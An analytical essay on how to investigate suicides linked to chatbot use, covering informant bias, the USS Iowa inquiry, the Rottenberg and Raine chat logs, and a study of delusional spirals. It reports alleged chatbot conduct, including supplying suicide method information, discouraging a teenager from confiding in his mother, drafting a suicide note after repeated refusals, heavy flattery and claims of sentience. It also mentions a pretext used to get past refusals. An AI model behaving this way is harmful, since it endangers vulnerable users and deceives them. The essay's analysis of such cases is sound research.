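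An error rate that high seems unlikely but possible. In Seville, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues diagnosed a disorder in 61.9 percent of a comparison group who had died suddenly of other causes, and nobody knows how many of those diagnoses were right. But the method does not always produce a figure near 90 percent. Freuchen and colleagues report in their summary that 25 percent of the young people they studied had a diagnosis, and their table lists only 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. These were children and young adolescents, in whom earlier studies had also found less mental illness, but the result shows that interviewers do not always diagnose a disorder after talking to the parents of someone who died by suicide.

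Hjelmeland and colleagues still support interviewing the bereaved. They recommend speaking to a relatively large number of people around each death and interpreting their accounts in light of their relationships to the person who died and to one another. This would suit an investigator who wants to know how someone came to spend every night with a chatbot. The critique has more force when a lawyer argues that the person was already mentally ill and would have died anyway. If nobody diagnosed the illness during the person's life, that argument may depend on the kind of posthumous diagnosis that Hjelmeland and colleagues reject.

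### Checking informants against the person

Like the Nunavut study, *Concordance of DSM-IV Axis I and II diagnoses* compares informants' accounts with those of living people. It reports similar results, with kappas above 0.79 for most of the main mental disorders and above 0.65 for most personality disorders. However, few people in the sample had a disorder, so the figures depend on a small number of cases. Agreement was also less consistent when the researchers scored personality traits by degree, perhaps because a relative can know that someone had a difficult personality without being able to say how difficult. Measured by Kendall's tau, a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.72.

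A comparison with medical records can include bereaved informants. Freuchen and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Mann, who compared diagnoses from psychological autopsies with those clinicians had made before the patients died, and found support for the method. Such a comparison is probably the best answer to Hjelmeland and colleagues, but it can cover only people who had seen a clinician, and their families were more likely to know that something was wrong.

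Investigators of a chatbot death also need to know what happened in the person's last months, and they depend on informants to tell them. In *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018) tested whether informants could report such events, using 416 living people aged 15 to 34 in rural China. They asked each person which of 64 possible events had happened to them, then asked two people who knew them the same questions. The first informant was usually a parent, spouse or other close relative, and the second a friend, colleague or neighbour. The researchers treated the person's own answers as correct.

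The table shows sensitivity, which is how often informants reported an event of a given type when the person had reported one. The last column gives the kappa for the first informant, which also accounts for people who had no such event.

| Type of event | First informant | Second informant | At least one of them | Both | Kappa, first informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family life | 63% | 54% | 73% | 40% | 0.49 |
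| Marriage | 55% | 46% | 62% | 39% | 0.53 |
| Health | 49% | 44% | 62% | 27% | 0.39 |
| Work and study | 26% | 30% | 45% | 11% | 0.21 |
| Legal and other | 14% | 16% | 22% | 8% | 0.15 |

Informants did best on events that a household shares, but still missed more than a third of them. They missed most of the trouble at work, in school or with the law, which a person can more easily hide. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study by Conner's group that similarly found substantial agreement on public, observable events and less on ambiguous ones.

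Zhang and colleagues recommend counting an event if either informant reports it, except for events in family life, where they prefer the first informant alone. They reason that informants often miss events but seldom invent them. This is sensible advice for a survey, because the errors tend to cancel out. First informants reported family events for 115 people, and 118 people reported such events themselves. Although these totals are close, 41 of the 115 had not reported a family event themselves, and first informants missed events that 44 other people reported. The first informant was therefore wrong about one person in five, which matters a great deal when an investigator has only one death to explain.

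Across the study's five types of event, there were 487 instances in which at least one informant reported something, and the person confirmed only 266 of them, or 55 percent. When both informants reported an event of the same type, the person confirmed 127 out of 137, or 93 percent. Some of the unconfirmed events may have been real, since people can hide things from a researcher too. However, both informants reported only 27 percent of what people reported about themselves. These counts suggest that an investigator of a single case can put a good deal of trust in two separate accounts that agree, but should not conclude that nothing happened just because neither informant mentioned it.

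A second informant seems to help less with states of mind. In earlier work with the same people, Zhang's group found that adding one did not significantly improve the information about hopelessness, impulsivity, anxiety or coping. In *Validity of proxy data obtained by different psychological autopsy information reconstruction techniques*, a single informant's answers gave impulsivity scores no different from people's own. That is reassuring about group averages, but combining the answers of two informants who both saw only a calm exterior will not reveal that someone had lost hope.

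No published study appears to compare what relatives say about a person's chatbot use with the logs. The Chinese results suggest that relatives would miss much of this use, because people mostly use chatbots alone and on a phone. A parent's statement that "he never used it" is therefore weak evidence that he didn't.

### How grief changes an account

Everyone in the Chinese study was alive, so their informants had no death to explain. A bereaved informant knows that the person died by suicide, and may look back on ordinary events as signs of what was coming. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026) call this retrospective reconstruction bias in *The epistemology of death*, a review of psychological autopsy and digital evidence. They note that a person's mood may seem to improve shortly before a suicide, sometimes because the person has reached a decision. A brother may now describe a cheerful last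 weekend as a warning, although anyone would have taken it as good news at the time. People also remember the last weeks more clearly than earlier ones, so they may give too much weight to whatever was new in those weeks, which for some families will be the chatbot.

Bereaved people also search their memories for a reason, and the Norwegian study suggests how this might affect the results. Freuchen and colleagues wrote to the parents of all 91 people under 16 whose deaths in Norway from 1993 to 2004 were classified as suicides. They interviewed 41 of the families, on average ten years after the death. For comparison, they interviewed the parents of 43 young people who had died in accidents in the same period. These parents had also lost a child suddenly and had to remember just as far back, but they had no suicide to explain. In the suicide group, 60 percent of parents recalled a stressful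 conflict in the two weeks before the death, compared with 12 percent in the accident group.

The simplest explanation is that conflicts often do come before a young person's suicide. But the researchers suspect that parents in the suicide group were also more likely to remember a conflict, because it helped them make sense of the death. Many of the conflicts had not seemed important at the time. A parent whose child was hit by a car has no reason to wonder about an argument the previous week, and may well have forgotten it. Comparison with the accident group accounted for the shock of losing a child and the passage of time, but not for the parents' need to understand why their child had wanted to die.

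The accident group also suggested an error in the other direction, with bereaved parents under-reporting their children's problems. All the parents completed a questionnaire on their child's emotional and behavioural difficulties, on which a higher score means more problems. The average score was 6.3 for the suicide group, 4.3 for the accident group, and 5.7 for a sample of 410 living children from Bergen, matched to the suicide group by age and sex. Freuchen and colleagues infer under-reporting because young people who die in accidents are unlikely to have had far fewer problems than average. Parents may forget small difficulties or want to remember a dead child kindly. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the Bergen sample was mostly urban, its parents described living children, and the accident victims were on average almost a year younger than the young people who died by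 suicide.

If this bias fully explained the accident group's lower score, and parents in the suicide group were equally biased, the suicide group's true average would have been about 7.7 instead of 6.3. The modest difference between that group and the living children would then look much larger. But parents looking for an explanation may exaggerate problems that other bereaved parents play down, so an investigator can't simply add 1.4 points to every score.

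The effect of guilt is harder to predict. A father who feels he should have noticed something may insist that there was nothing to notice, or he may describe his failures in such detail that they seem to have caused the death. Blaming others, such as a former partner, a doctor, a school or a technology company, can also relieve guilt. None of this requires dishonesty. A father can accurately report everything the chatbot wrote but leave out the argument he had with his daughter that evening because he cannot bear to think about it.

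Sometimes an informant doesn't know what happened. Of the 12 young Norwegians who had shown signs of depression before their suicide, 10 had been somewhat unwilling to talk to their parents about their difficulties, according to the parents. One girl's parents had been a little troubled that she never spoke about her life, but they assumed that most young people were reserved. Parents reported earlier suicide attempts for about 12 percent of the suicide group, compared with 35 percent in an American study of a similar age group. The difference may be real, or the Norwegian parents may not have heard about some attempts. Patient interviewing, which can help someone remember a forgotten argument, can't recover what they were never told, as was the case for Sophie Rottenberg's family.

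### The USS Iowa

Experts can make many of the same mistakes as relatives, and people are more likely to believe experts. On April 19, 1989, an explosion in one of the USS *Iowa*'s gun turrets killed 47 sailors. Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who led the Navy's investigation, had no surviving witnesses from inside the turret and very poor physical evidence. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-029-4*, sailors had removed the bodies without accurately recording where they lay and had thrown much of the damaged material overboard.

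Suspicion soon fell on Clayton Hartwig, who was in charge of the centre gun. His family had told the Navy about a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as the beneficiary. The Naval Investigative Service then found more that seemed to count against him. He had experimented with explosives and fallen out with a close friend. He had also reportedly talked about ways of dying and attempted suicide in high school. His family and some friends disputed parts of this account, including the claim that he was suicidal. Navy sources also leaked claims to the press that he had had a failed love affair with the shipmate, but investigators found no evidence of one.

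The FBI contributed an "equivocal death analysis", an opinion on Hartwig's state of mind. FBI analysts usually write these from material that other investigators have collected, whereas in a psychological autopsy the team interviews the informants itself. David Canter's encyclopedia article *Psychological autopsies* presents the FBI method as more open to bias. In August 1989 the head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, declared that Hartwig was the person most likely to have put a detonating device in the gun. Otto, Poythress and colleagues (1993), in *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel*, describe the FBI analysis as the main support for the Navy's conclusion.

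Several facts did not fit this conclusion well. The Naval History and Heritage Command points out that the insurance policy was more than two years old, which Milligan's report did not mention. Hartwig was about to leave the ship, so he was not due to work at the gun until his superiors put him back on the duty list the night before. A sailor who had implicated him under intense questioning withdrew the statement as soon as he was asked to sign it, but it still appeared in later documents and in testimony to Congress. When FBI laboratory tests did not support the theory of an electronic detonator, the Navy proposed a chemical one and still blamed Hartwig.

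The American Psychological Association organised the review and invited 12 psychologists to examine the FBI's work for the House Armed Services Committee, according to Poythress, Otto and colleagues (1993) in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*. The committee heard from 14 experts, 10 of whom judged the analysis invalid, according to the Roanoke Times' *Panels Blast Navy's Findings on USS Iowa Explosion* (1990). Otto and colleagues later examined the experts' reports and counted 11 of the 14 as critical of the Navy's and the FBI's conclusions. They also found that the experts differed considerably and agreed only in broad terms. The review exposed a weak conclusion, but it gave little reason to think that another group of psychologists would have reached the right one.

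The committee's report accused the Navy of an "excess of certitude". As quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast* (1990), it called the case against Hartwig "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that". The technical evidence soon weakened too. In May 1990, Frank Conahan of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported to the Senate on tests by Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia had found the supposed traces of a detonator at levels normal for gun turrets, including turrets on other battleships (Conahan, *Battleships*, 1990). Sandia also suggested that a mechanical rammer, whose operator was taking part in his first live firing, might have pushed the gunpowder into the gun too fast and too far.

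The Navy had tested this possibility with bags that contained mostly wooden pellets. When Sandia used bags of real powder, one exploded on the eighteenth trial. In the Los Angeles Times' *GAO's Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*, Senator Sam Nunn predicted that the findings would "essentially eviscerate the Navy's conclusion". But GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion*, a summary of Sandia's final report in August 1991, says Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove a deliberate act. That October the Navy's new head, Admiral Frank Kelso, said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig and offered his family "sincere regrets". He still maintained that nobody had established a plausible accidental cause.

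The case shows how investigators came to rely on a psychological portrait to fill a gap in the physical evidence. It can't show that the portrait was false, because nobody knows what caused the explosion. The investigators decided they had ruled out an accident, concluded that someone must have caused it deliberately, and then interpreted one man's life as that of a person who would do so. If they had looked as closely at other young sailors, they might have found an odd hobby, a broken friendship and some dark jokes in many of their lives. An investigator with thousands of pages of chat logs could make the same mistake much more easily, because almost anyone who confided in a chatbot for a year would have written something that looks ominous after their death.

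Milligan answered some of the criticism in Senate testimony quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, saying that the purpose of such an inquiry "is not to convict; it is to discover and learn". A coroner might say something similar about an inquest, which does not decide liability. But the Navy named Hartwig as the probable killer of 46 other men, and it is hard to see how his family could have taken comfort from knowing that this was not a conviction.

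### Transcripts, reporters and lawsuits

Many informants in a chatbot death will have read the transcripts before an investigator interviews them. Reading the transcripts can fill some gaps in what they knew, but it also makes hindsight bias worse. A mother who has read that her son was thinking of suicide in March will remember his silence at dinner that month differently.

Talking to reporters can also make accounts less reliable. People who tell a story many times tend to settle on one version of it, and a reporter is likely to be most interested in the parts about the chatbot. Friends and teachers then read the article. An investigator who interviews four of them may mistake their matching stories for corroboration, even though they all came from the same interview with the parents. The 93 percent in the Chinese study does not apply here, because researchers had no reason to think those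 informants were repeating a published account.

A lawsuit gives relatives a reason to describe the person as well before the chatbot and ill afterwards. This may reverse a usual effect of grief. Freuchen and colleagues suggest that a family may find it helpful to label a dead child as depressed, because the label helps explain the death. But a family that is suing may find the label damaging, because the company can use it as an alternative explanation. Once relatives have set out their account in court papers, they will also find it hard to change, even if they later remember something that complicates it.

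The company has the opposite interest, since it gains if the death appears to result from illness, drugs or trouble at home. It may also know more about the product than anyone else. The Navy was in a similar position with the *Iowa* because it ran the ship, held the evidence and investigated the explosion. Conahan reports that the Navy could no longer find the fibres it had described as coming from a detonator. The House committee's chairman, Les Aspin, spoke of "the inherent evils in any organization investigating itself", according to the Los Angeles Times. A company's own account of a death linked to its chatbot deserves the same suspicion, even if its staff are honest.

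Even so, a witness with a stake in the outcome may be right. The Los Angeles Times' *Hartwig Shipmate Defends Him as No ‘Suicidal Freak’* reports that Kendall Truitt told Congress that Hartwig did not cause the explosion. Truitt had a motive to say this, because he was the beneficiary of the insurance policy and had come under suspicion himself. But he was also one of the people who had known Hartwig best, and in the end the Navy did not have convincing proof that he was wrong.

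Investigators can partly avoid this problem by asking informants for what they wrote at the time. A text message to a sister about a son's sleeping, an e-mail to a school or a note of a call to a doctor shows what a parent had noticed before the death and before reading the chat log. These records will not cover everything, but grief or a lawyer's advice cannot have influenced them. Investigators should ask for the whole exchange, since a family or a company may select the messages that help its case.

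### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some precautions much better than others. Studies of living people provide direct evidence on combining two informants and on interviewing relatives to make a diagnosis. The 16-item checklist by Conner and colleagues has been tested only for whether different readers give a study the same marks, which doesn't show that a study with high marks has described the dead accurately.

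Sanz-Gómez and colleagues list sensible precautions, including trained interviewers, consensus meetings and a comparison group of people who had also died, but they did not measure how much any of these reduced error. *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly*, the rural Chinese study, likewise did not measure how much its separate interviews reduced error. These steps are still worth taking, but an expert witness who claims they have removed informant bias is going beyond the evidence.

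Two further studies would help show how large the errors are. The first could begin with people who have survived a suicide attempt. Chan and Chiu interviewed 71 such people in Hong Kong and, separately, someone who knew each of them. Heisel, Conwell and colleagues (2011) used a similar design in *Concordance of Self- and Proxy-reported Suicide Ideation in Depressed Adults* to find out whether people close to 109 depressed patients aged 50 and over could detect their suicidal thoughts. Researchers could add the chat logs of patients who consented, and ask informants how much the patient had used a chatbot and what for. They could also let a randomly chosen half of the informants read extracts before the interview and the other half only afterwards. The difference between the groups would show how far reading a log changes what people say they remember. The patients would have to approve the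 extracts, and some would reasonably refuse.

That study would leave out bereavement. To measure its effect, researchers need accounts from the same informants before and after a death. Parents in the Bergen survey, for example, filled in the questionnaire while their children were alive. If a child in such a survey later died, a team that had not seen the earlier answers could interview the parents and then compare the two accounts. Including accidental deaths would help separate the effects of grief from those of having a suicide to explain.

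This would take a large number of people. In a survey of 100,000 people, about 15 would die by suicide each year at roughly the American rate. If 45 percent of families took part, as in Norway, collecting 70 cases would take about ten years. Researchers could shorten the wait by pooling several existing surveys or by following patients at high risk, although their families may be more alert to warning signs than most.

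## What the chat logs show and what they leave out

A chat log is recorded before the death, so grief could not have altered it as it can alter a relative's memory. It is often dated, so an investigator can see that someone mentioned suicide in November instead of relying on a brother who thinks it was around Christmas. It also preserves the exact wording of both sides of the conversation, whereas a diary holds only the writer's words and a therapist's notes summarise a session afterwards.

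A log can also contain things that no relative or friend knew. If a family alleges that a chatbot talked someone out of seeing a doctor, for example, nobody but the person who died witnessed the conversation.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington until she quit in 2024 to travel. That summer she climbed Kilimanjaro. By autumn she was anxious, sleeping badly and looking for work, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. Her parents also connected her with doctors about physical symptoms. She had no history of mental illness. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

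Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, describes in her New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) how the family searched journals and voice memos for an explanation. In July, five months after the death, Sophie's best friend thought to check her chat logs. Chatterjee reports that they ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Much of the material was ordinary, including recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Sophie had used a prompt from Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry, and for months she had told it about her suicidal thoughts.

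In early November she wrote that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving, but that she didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone immediately. She also wrote that she was not being truthful with her therapist, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but she described it as a passing crisis and told them not to worry. The title of Chatterjee's report, according to which she told no one except ChatGPT, is therefore slightly too strong, although she did hide from everyone else how serious it was.

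Without the log, a psychological autopsy would probably have gone wrong. Investigators who interviewed the family within the usual two to six months could easily have finished before July. Sophie's parents would have described a short crisis that she seemed determined to get through. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and her best friend did not know how bad things were. Reiley remembers mornings when her daughter had clearly been on her phone for a while, but it never occurred to her that Sophie was spending hours with a chatbot. Their accounts would largely have agreed, because Sophie had reassured them all.

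The log is less clear about whether ChatGPT helped or harmed Sophie. ChatGPT recommended professional support, a safety plan, a list of emergency contacts and 988, the American crisis line. It also answered her questions about medication as if it were qualified to, and according to Reiley it never assessed how likely Sophie was to act on her thoughts. Chatterjee's employer, NPR, showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts. Whiteside thought that ChatGPT had responded to Sophie's requests rather than her state of mind, and that it should have explored why she wouldn't confide in her therapist. Whiteside's expertise makes her reading useful, but she already knew that Sophie had died, which may have influenced her judgment.

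The two published accounts of the log differ. Reiley writes in her essay that Sophie asked ChatGPT to improve the note she left for her parents. Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT twice refused to write the note, then wrote it when Sophie asked a third time. Both accounts could be true if they describe different drafts. An investigator should check the log itself, because journalists report only selected parts of it.

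### The dispute over Adam Raine's log

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chat log. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, at first largely for homework, and died in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. Their best-known evidence is a word count, which they say shows that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

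OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat log shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. They also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI also accused him of misusing ChatGPT by breaking rules that, according to Gizmodo, required parental permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

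These numbers may be accurate, but they are hard to interpret. The word count includes warnings. The full name of 988 is the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, so every reply that names it in full adds one to ChatGPT's total. Such replies can't explain the whole total, since 100 of them would account for only about 8 percent of the 1,275 mentions. ChatGPT also tends to write much longer messages than its users do, so mentions per thousand words would be a fairer comparison. That rate would still count a reply that pleaded with Adam to stay alive the same as one that encouraged him to die.

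OpenAI's referral count should be compared with the 377 flagged messages. If each of 100 referrals had followed a different flagged message, ChatGPT would have referred Adam to help after about 27 percent of them, though the proportion would be different if some of the flagged messages were ChatGPT's own. The rest of those replies and the messages that followed also matter, because a referral offers little protection if the chatbot supplies the dangerous information two messages later.

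*Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that The Washington Post made a third count from account data shared by the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because advice to talk to a parent could count as a referral without being a warning. The disagreement is about how much ChatGPT's referrals mattered. Nobody disputes that it gave some, and Adam's father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chat, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

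There is also little disagreement about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. The complaint itself quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He wrote this the day before he died, when despair may have affected his memory of childhood, so it is weaker evidence than a record made during those years. If he was right, he was vulnerable long before he used ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could still have made things worse.

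The chat log should settle part of the argument about misuse. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT first suggested the pretext he later used to get past its refusals. The order of the messages will show whether this is true, though a court may still have to decide how much it matters.

### How excerpts distort a log

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats. The objection has some merit. In one exchange, the amended complaint quotes ChatGPT's eventual compliance at length but reduces the refusal before it to a bracketed note, "Initially resists, providing crisis resources". OpenAI is also selective when it counts referrals without publishing the replies around them. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity, and later reported that the family wanted to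 keep only part of them sealed. This suggests that the parents were not trying to hide the context, although the part that stays sealed could also matter.

Suppose a log contains 5,000 replies, of which 40 are dangerous and 400 are protective. One lawyer quotes 20 of the dangerous replies, and the other quotes 20 of the protective ones. Every quotation is accurate, but a judge who read only the excerpts might think the chatbot was dangerous half the time. In the full log, protective replies outnumber dangerous ones by ten to one, and more than 90% of replies are neither. Even so, a single dangerous reply at the wrong moment could matter more than hundreds of protective ones.

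Excerpts also tend to come from the last days before the death. Readers who see only those miss the long stretch of homework and jokes that came earlier, and the preceding months seem to have been leading up to the end. The same hindsight affects relatives, but here the quotations make it look like documentary evidence.

### The study of delusional spirals

The most detailed attempt to code whole logs is a study of people who developed delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

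The researchers collected some logs through a survey, advertised publicly and by word of mouth, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, supplied others after removing identifying details. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not easily process, and logs that showed no sign of delusions.

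Five of the researchers began by reading samples of the logs and listing themes, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. They started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28. These cover flattery and agreement, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Some apply to the user's messages and others to the chatbot's. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each one together with the three messages before it. The model gave the message a score from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a code. Most codes required a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the codes about harm required at least 9.

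| Finding | Frequency |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
| Chatbot acknowledges the feelings behind those thoughts | 66.2% of such cases |
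| Chatbot discourages self-harm or refers the user to help | 56.4% of such cases |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates self-harm | 9.9% of such cases |

Flattery and agreement were even more common, though the paper reports them in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation, so romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who already spend long hours with a chatbot may be more likely to become romantically attached to it.

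To test the coding, seven of the researchers checked 560 messages, with three people judging each one without seeing the model's answer. Agreement among the researchers gave a kappa of 0.613, and agreement between the model and their majority view gave 0.566. These are respectable figures for such subjective judgements, but half of the messages were ones the model had flagged as matches. The model did worse on the other 280, which were chosen at random. It flagged 49 of them and the human majority flagged 25, but only 19 were flagged by both. If that pattern held throughout, the model would have flagged the coded behaviours about twice as often as people would have, so the percentages in the table that rest on the model alone may be too high.

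Two researchers checked all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and kept 69. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people may use many euphemisms for suicide. The 9.9 percent figure also represents only about seven cases.

There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to deaths. The researchers chose logs that showed delusions, and nothing publicly known about Rottenberg's or Raine's logs suggests delusions. Almost everyone in the study survived, and many volunteered their own logs. The four who gave their ages were between 30 and 55, while many of the best-known deaths are of teenagers. One participant supplied 31 percent of all the messages and two supplied nearly half, so some of the totals may mostly reflect two very heavy users.

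More seriously, the study had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter almost everybody, finding flattery in the log of someone who died explains very little. The researchers say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot identify a delusional conversation. The list also has no separate code for advising someone to hide their distress from a parent, one of the most important allegations in the Raine case. An investigator could borrow the method and some of the definitions but would need to write new codes and test them on different people.

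### What a complete record contains

A family's copy of a log is usually incomplete. The company may hold the rest, and getting it may take a court order. An investigator should ask for the following:

- All accounts, on every service the person used. OpenAI contends that Raine also got information from another AI service and a website. Someone may also have a second account for conversations they want to hide, and the main one could then look harmless.
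- Timestamps, converted to local time. Without them an investigator can't place messages on the life chart, see whether the person was awake all night, or tell whether a reply came five minutes or five days before the death. Eight of the 19 participants in the delusional spirals study supplied PDF or Word files, which had no message times.
- Deleted and regenerated messages. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. Moore and colleagues followed one branch and dropped the others, which is reasonable in a study of 391,562 messages. In a single death, the dropped branch might contain a warning the person read and rejected, or show that they kept asking until they got the answer they wanted.
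- Images and voice recordings. According to Raine's parents, he sent ChatGPT photographs of injuries. A transcript without them could make a reply look merely bland when it ignored an emergency. A recording can also reveal crying, slurred speech or sarcasm.
- Stored memory, meaning facts that the service carries from one conversation to the next. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT had stored his age and his description of it as his "primary lifeline". An investigator needs to know what the memory contained on each date, because the service may have changed it later.
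- System instructions from the company, and any the user added. ChatGPT called itself Harry because Rottenberg had told it to. Some instructions don't appear on the screen, and Moore and colleagues left such hidden messages out of their analysis while noting that they can influence the visible reply.
- The model version. A company can replace the model behind a product while the name stays the same, and safety tests of one version may not apply to another. The delusional spirals study could not establish which model nine of its participants had used.
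- Safety flags, with their scores, times and any action taken. These show what the company's systems detected. A flag is only a program's estimate, however. Raine's parents allege that the last image he sent, on the night he died, scored zero percent for self-harm risk.

### Why rerunning the prompts is not enough

If part of a log is missing, someone will probably suggest typing the person's messages into the chatbot again to see what it replies. The result would be a new conversation. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and usually picks each one partly at random. If the model gives option *i* a score of zᵢ, the chance of choosing it is typically

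pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how often the model picks something other than its favourite. Even if the model had a 95 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice each time, it would reproduce a reply of 100 words exactly only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). A different wording might mean the same thing, but the differences add up, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next.

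The replies also depend on the context. As *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* explains, the model predicts each word from the conversation so far and any instructions the developers have set, and it may draw on memories of other chats. An investigator who pastes one alarming question into an empty window removes all of this context, which may well make the company's chatbot look safer than it was. According to Information Age, OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Replaying the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. If the new replies differ from the originals, the person's next messages no longer respond to them, and nobody knows what the person would have written instead.

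Reruns can still be useful for testing the product. With the same model version and the full context, researchers could repeat a prompt several hundred times and estimate how often it produces a dangerous reply. They would need many repetitions, because even if 300 reruns produced no dangerous replies, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent (3 / 300, at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, someone who sent 400 such messages might receive four dangerous replies. Reruns also can't establish what the chatbot wrote to the person who died.

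### A sound way to code a log

Investigators first have to decide which parts of a log to read. Rottenberg's 1,800 pages would take 60 hours at two minutes a page, which is feasible, so two people should read all of them. The largest log in the delusional spirals study has 121,415 messages and would take about 337 hours at ten seconds a message. Investigators would have to sample a log of that size, and they should write down their sampling rules before they open it.

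A random sample alone could easily miss rare dangerous replies. If seven of 20,000 replies were dangerous, a random sample of 400 would miss all seven about 87 percent of the time. Investigators should therefore also read everything from fixed periods, such as the first month of use, the last month, and the week on either side of any known crisis. They should read every message flagged by a keyword search, a language model or the company's own systems, along with the messages around it. They should then take a random sample from each month of the remaining messages to see what the person normally talked about. This sample may also catch euphemisms that the searches missed. Investigators should report the results for each part separately, because combining them would make dangerous replies look more common than they were.

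Coders need written definitions, with examples, of protective and harmful replies. A protective reply might name a crisis service, encourage the person to tell someone in particular, ask about immediate danger, or question a hopeless belief. A harmful reply might supply information that makes self-harm easier, discourage the person from telling anyone, or endorse a delusion. Coders should be able to give one reply both labels, and should also record replies to people at risk that fit neither definition. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT once advised him to get medical attention and, a few hours later, told him it was wise not to open up to his mother, so counting only one of these replies would badly misrepresent that day.

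Two people should code the same material separately. They should code each reply before reading what came next, so that they judge it by what was visible at the time. Staff can remove names and anything that reveals the death, and mix in conversations from living users who agreed to take part, some of whom had also mentioned suicide. The coders would then not know which person had died or who was paying for the work. The Nunavut researchers disguised their narratives for much the same reason.

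Investigators should publish agreement between coders for each code as well as overall. In the delusional spirals study, the kappa for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was only 0.45 between human coders and 0.08, barely better than chance, between the model and people. The overall kappa does not show this. A third person can settle disagreements, but the report should include the coders' original answers. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people read them, and a death investigation should use it only for filtering.

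The proportion of all replies that were harmful will look tiny if the person also used the chatbot for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. It is more useful to report how often the chatbot gave protective, harmful or mixed replies after the person had disclosed a risk, and whether this changed over the months. Shared definitions would be especially useful in California, where a court has joined a number of ChatGPT mental health cases into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI. If each side designs its own count, the court will get more figures like 1,275 and "more than 100". No published study appears to have tested blinded coding on the logs of people who died, so the first teams to try it should expect to revise their definitions.

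### What no log contains

Even a complete and carefully coded log doesn't show how the person reacted to a reply. Reiley thinks her daughter found ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points". She may be right, but she is guessing from her daughter's silence. Someone who receives a crisis number and types nothing more that evening may have called it, dismissed it or fallen asleep. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the 988 crisis line number, and it is still unclear whether she used it.

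Logs also contain only the user's account of what happened offline. According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she said nothing. The log can't show whether she saw it. OpenAI's argument that people ignored his cries for help depends partly on such statements. Because Adam can't be questioned about them, an investigator should treat them as claims and interview the people he described.

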